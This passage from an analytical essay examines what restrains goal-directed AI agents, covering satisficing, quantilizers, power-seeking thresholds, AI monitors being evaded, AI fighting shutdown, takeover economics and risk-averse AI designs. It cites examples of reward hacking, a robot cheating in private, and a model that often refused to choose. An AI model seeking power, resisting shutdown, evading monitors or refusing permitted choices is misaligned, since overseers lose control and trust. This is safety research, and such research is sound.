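Byrnes is more pessimistic about systems that learn mainly by reinforcement learning, without much human imitation. He expects them to have nothing like a wish for approval unless programmers deliberately build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. He thinks rewarding a robot whenever someone sees it following the rules would instead teach it to want people to notice it following the rules, which is a reason to behave well in public and cheat in private. He takes no position on whether the approval-like behaviour of language models will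 last as they become more capable, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

Developers could try to build in satiation, for example by giving no extra reward for work beyond what the user asked for. This would help on many tasks, because someone who asks for a restaurant booking usually wants only one. But on long and difficult tasks it is hard to say in advance how much work is enough, and an agent that stops too early will lose customers to one that keeps going.

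## Limits from scarce time, energy and computation

Even an agent with a single drive that never weakened would sometimes have good reason to stop. Looking for a better option takes time, energy and computation, and after a while the likely improvement is worth less than the resources needed to find it. Someone who only wants to save money on a fridge should stop driving between shops before the petrol costs more than any discount she could find.

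The strength of this limit depends on how much time, energy and computation an agent needs to search for better options, and more capable agents tend to need less. A faster thinker, for example, can compare more fridges in an evening. So we need to know how much further an agent goes when thinking takes few resources, and whether anyone could design an agent that would still stop early.

### Looking for something good enough

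Economists have often modelled people as if they knew all their options, could put a value on every outcome and always worked out which option was best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that anyone does this in a choice of any complexity. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences for the next eight moves by each player. When Simon tried two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences because he looked for one that led to a clearly won position instead of the best possible one.

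Simon's example was someone selling a house, who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Buyers may come one at a time, so she can't compare all the offers and pick the highest. Simon soon named this way of choosing "satisficing". It is a form of bounded rationality, which means choosing well given limited time, information and computation. According to Competition Policy International, the term "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957 in a book of Simon's collected papers.

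A satisficer can still demand a lot if its standard is high. Simon suggested that the standard rises when an agent finds good options easily and falls when it struggles to find them. A seller who gets three offers above $15,000 in her first week will probably start hoping for $18,000. If this is right, a more capable agent will often raise its standard because it finds good options more easily, much as Keynes's workers came to want more as they could buy more.

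A seller who gets no acceptable offers can either lower her price or advertise in the next town. Simon connected this choice with persistence, since a more persistent agent searches more for new options and lowers its standard less. If the seller knew what it cost to find another buyer, there would be a best degree of persistence, and holding out any longer would be a mistake. But Simon's main point was that people usually don't know such things.

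In an appendix, he worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who does know the odds. She should accept an offer only if it is at least as good as what she can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything between $10,000 and $20,000, and she must sell by Friday. On Friday she will take whatever she is offered, which averages $15,000, so on Thursday she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of Thursday's offers will be that good, and those will average $17,500. Her acceptance price on Wednesday is therefore $16,250 (halfway between $15,000 and $17,500), because that is what she can expect by waiting. Her acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches, although she wants money just as much.

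### How far cheaper search takes an agent

A simple example shows how much the effort of searching matters. Suppose an agent's options are worth anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent decides in advance how many options to draw at random, uses some of its resources on each draw, and takes the best option it finds. The best of *n* options is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one option, 0.67 for two and 0.9 for nine.

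Each draw adds less than the one before. The ninth raises the average by 1/90, or about 0.011, and the tenth raises it by 1/110, or about 0.009. An agent that loses 0.01 for each draw should therefore stop at nine, while one that loses only 0.0001 should go on to 99.

| Cost of each draw | Best number of draws | Average best option | Total cost of search | Optimisation power of an average result |
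|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.3 bits |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 6.6 bits |

The agent has the same goal in both rows and wants it equally badly. Reducing the resources needed for search is enough to double its optimisation power, because an option worth 0.90 is in the top tenth of all options and one worth 0.99 is in the top hundredth. In this example, the agent gains about one bit of optimisation power each time those resources fall to a quarter.

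The agent in the second row also spends only about a ninth as much on searching. It would seem to have tried much harder than the other agent if we judged them by their results, but much less hard if we judged them by what they gave up.

The agent does even better if it can decide after each draw whether to go on. Its best policy is then to set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which is what a satisficer does. If each draw lowers the payoff by 0.01, the best standard is about 0.86, and if each draw lowers it by 0.0001, the best standard is about 0.99. So a maximiser whose payoff falls as it searches will behave like a satisficer with a well-chosen standard. A commenter on *In Praise of Maximizing – With Some Caveats* (Althaus, 2015) similarly argued that a maximiser can count the resources used in searching as part of its problem.

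When an agent stops searching, we can't tell whether it has met a fixed standard or whether continuing would take too much time, energy or computation. One way to find out is to make search take less of these resources. An agent with a fixed standard will stop at the same point as before, while one that was only saving resources will raise its standard.

### When more thinking is worth it

Thinking is also a kind of search, and it takes time. In work published around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each further step of computation as an action that an agent should take only if the expected improvement in its choice is worth the time.

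Suppose a chess player thinks that move A gives her a 60% chance of winning and move B gives her 55%. Another minute of thought has a 20% chance of showing that B really gives her 75%, and an 80% chance of showing that it gives her only 50%. If B turns out to be better, she will switch to it and raise her chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Otherwise she will play A, as she would have done anyway. The minute is therefore worth 3 percentage points on average (0.2 × 15). She should keep thinking only if using up a minute of her clock lowers her chance of winning by less than that.

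More thought would be worth nothing here if B could turn out to be at most 58%, because she would still play A even if she came to understand the position much better. So an agent that weighs thought this way won't keep studying its goal indefinitely, and will often act on rough estimates when better ones wouldn't change what it does.

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. An agent that did this perfectly would have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. A real agent therefore has to stop deliberating at some point without proof that it is the right one. Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as considering only the benefit of the next step of computation.

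In 2020, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into a general approach to studying the human mind, called resource-rational analysis. They suggest that many apparent errors are sensible uses of a limited brain. For example, when people guess an unfamiliar number, they often start from one they know and don't adjust it enough. This can be sensible, because at some point a better guess isn't worth the extra effort. But almost any behaviour looks sensible if we assume the right limits on time and effort, so the approach is more convincing when researchers predict in advance how people's answers will change if, say, they have less time or get more money for a correct answer.

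It is also possible to stop too early for no good reason, as models often did when they measured blocks for Everitt and colleagues.

### Tiredness, berries and giving up

People get tired of mental work even though they seldom calculate the value of continuing. Robert Kurzban and co-authors proposed in 2013 that this fatigue tracks opportunity cost, the value of the best thing someone could be doing instead. A student who is exhausted after an hour of statistics can often still play a difficult video game. If she had run out of mental fuel, she should find the game too hard as well. According to Kurzban's group, statistics feels hard because it occupies abilities she could use for something more rewarding, and it feels harder with a phone on the desk because the phone offers such an alternative.

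This seems right about much everyday tiredness, though not all of it. Someone who has been awake for thirty hours will be bad even at things she would love to do.

A person who spends time on one goal has less time for others. AI systems may face much less of this tradeoff, because a company can start a second copy of a model while the first keeps working. The second copy uses chips and electricity that the company could have used for something else, but an agent that doesn't pay for them may not take that into account.

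Biologists have a precise rule for when an animal should stop what it is doing and go elsewhere. Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that a forager that wants as much food per minute as possible should leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls to the average rate it can get overall, including the time it spends travelling. Suppose a woman is picking berries from identical bushes, and each minute at a bush yields fewer berries than the last:

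| Minutes at each bush | Berries in the last minute | Berries per bush | Berries per minute if bushes are 2 minutes apart | Berries per minute if bushes are 8 minutes apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 26 | **5.20** | 2.36 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 33 | 4.71 | **2.54** |
| 6 | 2 | 35 | 4.38 | 2.50 |

If the bushes are 2 minutes apart, she should leave each one after 3 minutes, because a fourth minute would yield only 4 berries, while she averages 5.2 per minute by moving on. If they are 8 minutes apart, she should stay for 5 minutes.

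Greater capability can make an agent either more or less persistent, depending on which ability improves. If a berry picker learns to walk faster, she gives up on each bush sooner because the next one takes less time to reach. If she learns to pick twice as fast and the bushes are 2 minutes apart, she should leave each bush after 2 minutes instead of 3, but she will have stripped it more thoroughly, taking 30 berries instead of 26. Counting attempts or minutes can therefore be a misleading way to measure how hard an agent is pushing.

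The berry picker leaves one bush for another but keeps the goal of finding berries. Carsten Wrosch and co-authors have studied people who might do better to abandon the goal itself, because they can't reach it. In work published in 2003, they found that people who said they could easily let go of unattainable goals tended to report greater well-being, as did people who readily took up new ones. These are people's own reports, and well-being could partly be the cause, since it is probably easier to let go of a goal when the rest of life is going well. But the result makes sense, because a man who will never play professional football can put the time into his job, his children or a Sunday team.

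Scarcity restrains an agent with a single goal only while the agent is short of some resource. Such an agent will leave a poor method for a better one, as the berry picker leaves a bush, but it puts everything it saves back into the same goal. If it has resources with no better use, even a tiny improvement justifies using them. By its own standards, the imaginary AI that built machinery around a star to check on a coin wasn't wasting the star, because it had no other use for it.

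### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Developers could try to avoid this by building an agent that settles for meeting a fixed standard, however easy search becomes. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives a reason to doubt that the agent would stay that way.

Armstrong's satisficer is content when its expected utility reaches a set level. If its target is nine paperclips, being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough. A maximiser with the same goal will do at least as well on average, because it always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser. If it is good at rewriting itself, this may be much easier than working out a complicated plan.

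A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to turn itself into a maximiser. Sally has a target of nine paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, since they meet her target, so before the toss she expects only 8.5 on average. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expect an average of nine. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

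The example works only because the target is the highest anyone could reach in this game. With a target of 8.5, Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She also wouldn't need to if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, because she could plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong accepted this, but took it to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser.

When a satisficer already has a satisfactory plan, the argument shows only that it might accept becoming a maximiser. Another commenter asked why it would change, and Armstrong replied that both courses meet the target, so the agent has no particular reason to stay as it is. Its choice then depends on how it breaks ties. Simon made the same point in 1955, when he wrote that we can't predict which of several satisfactory moves a chess player will choose unless we know the order in which he considers them.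 A satisficer may never think of rewriting itself if it tries familiar methods first, but it may do so at once if it starts by looking for ways to improve itself.

Some commenters thought Armstrong had defined the satisficer badly. They preferred an agent that values only its first nine paperclips, so it would gain nothing from holding out for a tenth. It would also be more cautious. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips averages out at ten. That is enough for Armstrong's satisficer, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. The commenters' agent would refuse the gamble if it had a better chance of making nine in the ordinary way. But it is still a maximiser, and could go on counting its paperclips forever to become slightly surer that it has nine.

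Armstrong's argument depends on three assumptions: that the agent can rewrite itself or build another agent using few resources, that the new agent will have the same goal, and that nobody will punish it for being a maximiser. The second is hard to meet, since human developers still can't reliably give an AI system exactly the goal they intend. Stopping an agent from changing its own program wouldn't be enough to prevent maximising because, as commenters pointed out, the agent could build a separate maximiser, which might carry on after the satisficer was satisfied.

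### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design called a quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the things a sensible person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights.

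Suppose the task is to make money on the stock market, and a human investor is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The most profitable plan works by causing a market crash, which the designers forgot to rule out. A maximiser will choose that plan every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it causes a crash 1 time in 100, compared with 1 time in 1,000 for the human investor.

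The quantilizer is ten times as likely as the human to cause the crash, which is the largest increase possible at *q* = 0.1. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's general result that a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted distribution to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as great. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer would pick from the best ten plans and could be 100 times as dangerous as the human. If we measure optimisation power from the human's distribution, each extra bit doubles the harm that the guarantee allows.

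Cheaper computation doesn't weaken this limit. A quantilizer that could rank the plans a million times faster would still choose the crash only 1 time in 100. Taylor's design also gives a partial answer to Armstrong. If the people in the trusted distribution almost never respond to a task by building a maximiser, the quantilizer will almost never do so either, even if that would score very well. (It would be unwise to base the distribution on what AI developers do all day.)

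But the guarantee is useful only if the trusted distribution is safe enough that multiplying its expected harm by 1/*q* is still acceptable, and if it contains good enough plans. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, *q* would have to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to find such a plan reliably, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the human's expected harm. So this limit works best on tasks that people can already do fairly well.

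The designers must also count harms separately from hidden benefits, because the two can cancel out in an average. Suppose half of a person's actions have side effects that gain 100 points, the other half have side effects that lose 100, and the designers know only that the average is 0. If the harmful actions are also the ones that score best on the stated goal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will take only those and lose 100 points on average.

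In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when hidden benefits are limited but hidden harms aren't. If the harms are limited and the benefits aren't, either plain imitation or plain maximising has the better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey thinks this last case applies to an AI system with a fully general, autonomous task, because even ordinary human actions can have enormous consequences much later.

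Quantilizers limit harm less well when they make repeated choices. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes ten separate choices, it can be up to ten times as likely as a human to pick a particular option each time. A harmful ten-step plan can then be up to ten billion (10¹⁰) times as likely as it would be from a human. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but relies on an extra assumption about how the harms of different steps are related.

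The choice of distribution matters even for a single decision. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), Alexander Turner found that the tendencies his theorems describe for maximisers also hold for a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option equal probability. Thorstad's objections to those theorems apply here too, but the result makes sense, because an agent that picks from the top tenth of everything it could do has no particular reason to behave like a person.

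Carey tested quantilizers in three simple computer environments, each with a stated reward that didn't quite match the real aim:

- The driver of a car in a valley got points for being far to the right. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
- A simulated hopping robot got points for leaning forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
- A pinball player got points for a high score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever, which Carey had decided to count as cheating.

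The quantilizers learned from recordings of people doing the tasks, and did better than the maximisers at the real aim in all three. Compared with plain imitators, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was much better at making the robot hop, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse with the car and the pinball table. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The experiments were small, with five training runs for each method, and the quantilizers could only approximate the distribution that the theory assumes.

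In the simplest version of a newer research programme, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the agent tries to make the average value of some quantity equal to a target, so too much is as bad as too little. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips then has no reason to make a million. But it could meet the target by tossing a coin and making either none or 200, so the target alone doesn't determine how carefully it will behave.

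## Limits from opposition, uncertainty and diminishing returns

An agent that has thought long enough can still fail when it acts, because other people may stop it or something unexpected may happen. For example, suppose an agent can get 60 units of something it wants for certain by cooperating with the people around it, or use force to get 100 units with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Force yields 100*p* units on average, so if the agent values every unit equally, it will prefer force when *p* is above 0.60.

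Most people get less from each extra unit of something, so a first winter coat matters much more to them than a tenth. If the agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of what it gets, 60 units give it about 7.75 points and 100 units give it 10, so it will use force only if *p* is above about 0.775. An agent that wants no more than 60 units has no use for the other 40, so it never gains by force.

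If all three agents start with a *p* of 0.5, they all cooperate. If they become more skilful and *p* rises to 0.7, the first turns to force. At 0.9 the second does too, while the third still cooperates. As with Carlsmith's employee, better odds change what two of the agents do, though their goals stay the same. How much the odds must improve depends on the shape of each agent's goal.

Capability may also increase what an agent could win. The table also includes a larger prize and a fourth agent whose satisfaction levels off. This agent gets 1 − e^(−0.02*x*) points from *x* units, which approaches 1 as *x* grows but never reaches it.

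| How the agent values units | *p* needed for a prize of 100 | *p* needed for a prize of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Square root | 0.775 | 0.077 |
| Levels off | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Wants no more than 60 | Never gains | Never gains |

Diminishing returns alone don't restrain an agent much when the stakes are huge. The square-root agent will give up a guaranteed 60 units for about an 8% chance of 10,000. The agent whose satisfaction levels off won't accept a chance below about 70%, however large the prize, because 60 units already give it 70% of its maximum satisfaction.

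### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

Carlsmith lists what else must be true before an AI system would try to seize power. The system must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider seizing power as an option. It must also care about the results of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and use it. Finally, it must prefer seizing power to its best alternative.

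He expects AI systems to meet the first two conditions, or come close, because running a company or a week-long science project requires most of the same abilities. He is much less sure about the third, which depends on the chance of success and on the same four attitudes that the employee in his example had to weigh before stealing. He calls these satisfaction (with the peaceful option), ambition (how much the agent values the prize), inhibition (about the means) and failure aversion.

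Each of these can change the decision. Suppose the agent that values every unit equally would have to lie to make the attempt, and that it minds lying as much as losing 20 units. It then needs a *p* above 0.80 instead of 0.60.

This is a more useful way to think about power-seeking than asking whether power would help the agent, since it nearly always would. Tarsney accepts that predictions about AI systems need well-founded assumptions about what they would lose or risk by seeking power. Carlsmith's list also suggests more than one way to prevent power-seeking. People reduce theft, for example, by fitting locks and by teaching children not to steal, and neither has to work perfectly on its own.

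### Resistance, punishment and rivals

Other people can make force less likely to succeed and failure worse. If the first agent would lose 40 units it already has by failing, *p* must be above about 0.71, because 100*p* − 40(1 − *p*) has to exceed 60.

Greater capability weakens this limit if the opponents stay the same. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, measures the damage people could do to an AI system as a fraction of what the system could produce. If people can destroy 20 units, a system that could produce 100 would lose 20% of its output by fighting them, while one that could produce 10,000 would lose 0.2%. The more capable system therefore has much less reason to care about the same threat.

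But opponents usually become more capable too. Carlsmith points out that by the time the first superintelligent AI system exists, slightly weaker systems will already have improved computer security and may be monitoring the new one, and rival companies will have powerful systems of their own. So opposition weakens only when an agent's capability grows faster than that of the people and machines that might resist it.

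Rival AI systems are a less dependable check than rival people, because they might cooperate with each other or stop following human direction at the same time. Copies of one model are especially likely to share faults.

In Mohseni's simple model of AI systems policing one another, each type of system spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 20% of their resources to humans and badly behaved ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the badly behaved systems and confiscate 60% of their resources, that type loses 30% on average. It keeps 70%, less than the 80% the well-behaved type keeps, so it dies out. But if badly behaved systems get good enough at hiding that monitors catch only 30% of them, they lose 18% on average, keep 82%, and take over.

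If the monitors are drawn from the same population, there is a tipping point. With these numbers, bad behaviour dies out if fewer than a third of the systems are badly behaved, but above a third it spreads to all of them because too few honest monitors are left. The model leaves out a lot, such as the chance that developers might replace the whole population after a scandal, but it gives a good reason not to count several powerful rivals as several independent safeguards.

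### Trade and reputation

An agent that fights its trading partners loses what they would have sold it. A more capable agent can lose more this way, because it often has more to gain from peaceful work. A brilliant surgeon who robs a bank risks a higher salary than a mediocre surgeon would. If force brings 100 units when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, an agent that values each unit equally will prefer force to 60 units from cooperation only if its probability of success, *p*, is above 0.60. If cooperation brings 90 units instead, *p* must be above 0.90.

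But the gains from force may grow too. If greater capability doubles both amounts, to 120 and 200, the required probability is still 0.60. Mohseni proves something similar about an AI system that doesn't care about people and trades with them only for what they supply. If the system could produce 70% as much without them, it will give them at most 30% of all resources, because it would do better alone if it gave them more. This limit is the same whether the system is barely more productive than humans or a million times as productive.

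How much the system will give people depends on how well it could manage without them. If it could produce 90% as much by itself, it will give them at most 10% of the resources. In Mohseni's model, whether that is enough depends on how productive AI makes resources in human hands. If AI makes them five times as productive, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as they were before AI, so 10% is too little. If AI makes them twenty times as productive, people need only a twentieth, so 10% is enough.

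Mohseni assumes that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable. This is plausible for office work, and American farmers similarly kept far fewer horses and mules once they had tractors, although the animals were no worse at pulling ploughs than before. But a system could be far better than any human at science and still need people to run mines and repair power lines. Economists have also argued that new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing. Trade would then continue to restrain even a very capable system.

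People might accept a peaceful deal with an AI that left them poorer than they were before AI. A hard bargainer will offer only a little more than the other side could get by refusing, and people who would lose a conflict could get very little by refusing. If many groups could supply what the AI needed, they would also undercut one another, so the AI's dependence on humans in general wouldn't protect any particular group.

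Reputation gives an agent a reason to hold back when cheating in one deal would lose it later ones. Suppose an agent can gain 100 units by cheating a customer, but nobody will deal with it again. If it stays honest, it will gain 20 units this year and every year after. If the agent values each year's units at 90% of the previous year's, honesty is worth 200 units to it (20 ÷ 0.1), so it won't cheat. If it values them at only half the previous year's, honesty is worth 40 units (20 ÷ 0.5), so it will cheat.

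A more capable agent may have more future business to lose, which strengthens this limit, but it may also be better at cheating undetected, which weakens it. I see no general reason why either effect should be larger. Which one is larger probably depends on how easily customers can check what they were sold.

### Law

Law makes trade and punishment more reliable, since a court can enforce a contract and confiscate a thief's house. Some writers hope it will also restrain AI systems whose values differ from ours. Mohseni discusses the economist Robin Hanson's view that a legal system everyone accepts matters more than shared values. Mohseni also discusses Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts. A court could then punish an AI system by taking its property.

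An agent that obeys the law only to avoid penalties still weighs what it would gain by breaking the law against what it would lose. A more capable agent may be better at evading the police, which weakens this limit, but it may also have become rich under rules it would like to keep, which strengthens it. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems, which might not need anything from humans or risk anything by attacking them. Mohseni adds that if AI systems end up enforcing the law, how well it restrains agents depends on what the enforcers care about.

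None of this applies to an agent that treats the law as a side constraint, but it isn't clear how far current models do. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between safe and risky options in many settings. Several of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, paid surprisingly little attention to details such as legal constraints and treated each choice as a calculation. The choices were hypothetical, so the same models might behave better or worse on a real job.

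### Delay

Wheat takes months to grow however clever the farmer is. If a project needs 10 days of thinking and 90 days of building, an agent that thinks a hundred times as fast will finish it in just over 90 days instead of 100. Greater capability doesn't shorten this kind of delay unless the agent finds a faster way to build or learns enough from each experiment to need fewer of them.

Delay restrains forceful agents mainly by giving other people time to notice. Suppose a secret plan has a 5% chance of being discovered each month and works if nobody discovers it. A plan that takes a year has a 54% chance of success (0.95¹²), and one that takes six months has a 74% chance (0.95⁶). In the choice between 60 units and 100, the agent that values units equally would accept the six-month plan but not the year-long one, while the square-root agent would reject both. Greater capability can therefore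 change an agent's decision even if it only halves the time a plan takes.

How much delay matters also depends on the agent's patience. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI system that could fight humans to avoid being shut down. In this model, a short-sighted system doesn't fight even when shutdown is quite likely, because it won't give up reward now for reward later. For example, suppose fighting reduces the system's reward by 10 units this year and adds 2 units in every later year. Those later units are worth 18 in total to a system that values each year's reward at 90% of the previous year's, but only 2 to a system that values it at half.

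Patience therefore makes an agent more careful of its reputation, but also readier to fight for a long future. A patient agent may also wait if it expects its chance of success to rise, for example from 0.5 this year to 0.9 next year. People who foresee this have a reason to stop the agent while they still can. Mohseni shows that they might do so even when letting an AI system continue could have benefited both sides, because the system can't credibly promise to treat them well once it is stronger.

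### Uncertainty

An agent can also hold back because it doesn't know what it will need. In a forum discussion of *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), one participant argued that the future is inherently chaotic, so even a superintelligent system could predict only some of it. Such an agent shouldn't pursue its current plan so far that it exhausts a resource it might need later. He added that a messy superintelligence could still endanger humans if they were a real threat to it. Otherwise, he doubted that it would bother to wipe them out, just as hunting down every ant would be a poor use of our energy.

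Others replied that unpredictability may limit which futures an agent can reach without changing which one it tries to reach. Even humans, who predict rather badly, seem able to bring about plenty of terrible futures. One person pointed out that some people already want to fill the reachable universe with happy beings, without wasting a single solar system, although they are as uncertain about the future as anyone else. Another agreed with the first speaker, arguing that pursuing resources without limit would make an AI system less capable.

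Uncertainty about future needs gives an agent good reason not to use everything up, but no reason to leave things for others. Suppose a man in a cabin burns one log a night, and winter will last either 4 more nights or 10. If he knew it would last 7, he would gather 7 logs. Since he doesn't know, he gathers 10 to be safe, and may leave 6 unburnt. Uncertainty makes him burn his wood less freely, but it also makes him cut down more trees. An AI system unsure of its future needs might similarly preserve a forest or a power station while making sure nobody else controlled it.

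*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that when running out of resources would end an agent's activity, the need to survive can make it either more cautious or more reckless under uncertainty. A trader with plenty of money will avoid bets that could ruin him, but one who must find £5,000 by tonight or lose his business may bet his last £500 on a horse. The person who employed him may not share that need and would much rather keep the £500.

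An agent can also be uncertain about what other people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes assistance games, in which a robot tries to serve a person's goals but has to learn what they are. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 20. If it goes ahead without asking, she loses 2 points on average. If it asks first, and she allows the plan only when it is good for her, she gains 6 points on average (0.6 × 10). The robot should therefore ask first and accept being stopped.

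This limit weakens as the robot learns. If it becomes 99% sure that she will like the plan, going ahead is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9, so it will stop asking if a question takes more than 0.2 points' worth of her time. She then loses her chance to correct the robot, which is a problem only if it has confidently misunderstood her.

A more capable agent generally faces less uncertainty, because it forecasts better and so needs smaller reserves and is harder to surprise. But it may also try things that nobody has done before, and nobody knows how those will turn out. It might be very good at predicting next week's weather and still have little idea what would happen if it tried to take over a country.

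### Agents that are easy to satisfy

The limits described so far would matter little to an agent that could use force with almost no chance of failure, so some researchers want to change the agent's goal itself. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra unit matters less to them than the last. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers would pay it for its work and let it spend the money on nearly anything it liked.

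The proposal is a precaution in case a system turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose the system wants paperclips, values each additional unit of resources equally however many it already has, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer.

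The system that Thornley and MacAskill recommend would have a ceiling on its satisfaction, like the agent in the third row of the earlier table. It gets 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) points from *w* dollars, so the whole universe is worth about 1 point and a 50% chance of getting it is worth about 0.5. Suppose the system also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. An offer of about $394 is still enough to buy its cooperation, because $394 is worth slightly over 0.98 points, and 51% of that is just over 0.5. Spread out over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

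The level of risk aversion doesn't have to be exact. A system that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would require about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superhuman work. But a system that was far too risk-averse might steal $10 that it was almost sure to get away with instead of working for a larger but less certain payment.

A risk-averse system could still be hard-working. Its satisfaction curve describes which gambles it would take, and Thornley and MacAskill think developers could train it to work just as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth. If so, an agent could be highly goal-directed and persistent but have little interest in seizing power.

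The deal works only while the system thinks it is more likely to get paid than to succeed by force. If it were sure of receiving $800, it would need a better than 99.97% chance of taking over before it would try. But if it thought people were only 95% likely to pay, a 96% chance would be enough. An agent with small desires can also use force to make sure of getting what it wants. The agent that wanted no more than 60 units never gains by force if it is certain to get them by cooperating, but if there is a 5% chance that people will break their promise, it will prefer force once *p* is above 0.95.

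Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment wouldn't restrain an extremely powerful system that was nearly certain of success. They hope that slightly weaker systems, which would have to worry that any opportunity might be a test, could be paid to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe. One objection is that a cautious system might just take the money and wait for better odds. Some people would prefer a reckless system, because a failed takeover attempt would be a convincing warning. This seems dangerous, because the attempt might succeed.

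It is also uncertain whether training can make a system cautious when the stakes are very high, because developers can let it practise with small sums but can't give it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make cautious choices when the stakes were low and then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option, cooperation, 2% of the time. Two of the training methods raised this to around 70%, and a third raised it to 52%. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a big jump in stakes, but even at 70% the model fails to choose the safe option about three times in ten, which is too often for a safeguard to be relied on.

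Without such training, models may be moving the other way. Mikaelson and colleagues offered OpenAI models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the sure number of tokens that each model found equally attractive. For a model that valued every token equally, that number would be about 10. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. In the choice between 60 units and 100, a risk-neutral agent turns to force at a lower chance of success than a risk-averse agent does.

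How a model treats tokens in an imaginary game may be weak evidence of how it would treat real money or power. The researchers also tested only even odds, while an attempt to seize power might have a very small or very large chance of success. Two Anthropic models were exceptions to the trend. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models and more sensitive to the details of each case. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was so cautious that it often refused to choose.
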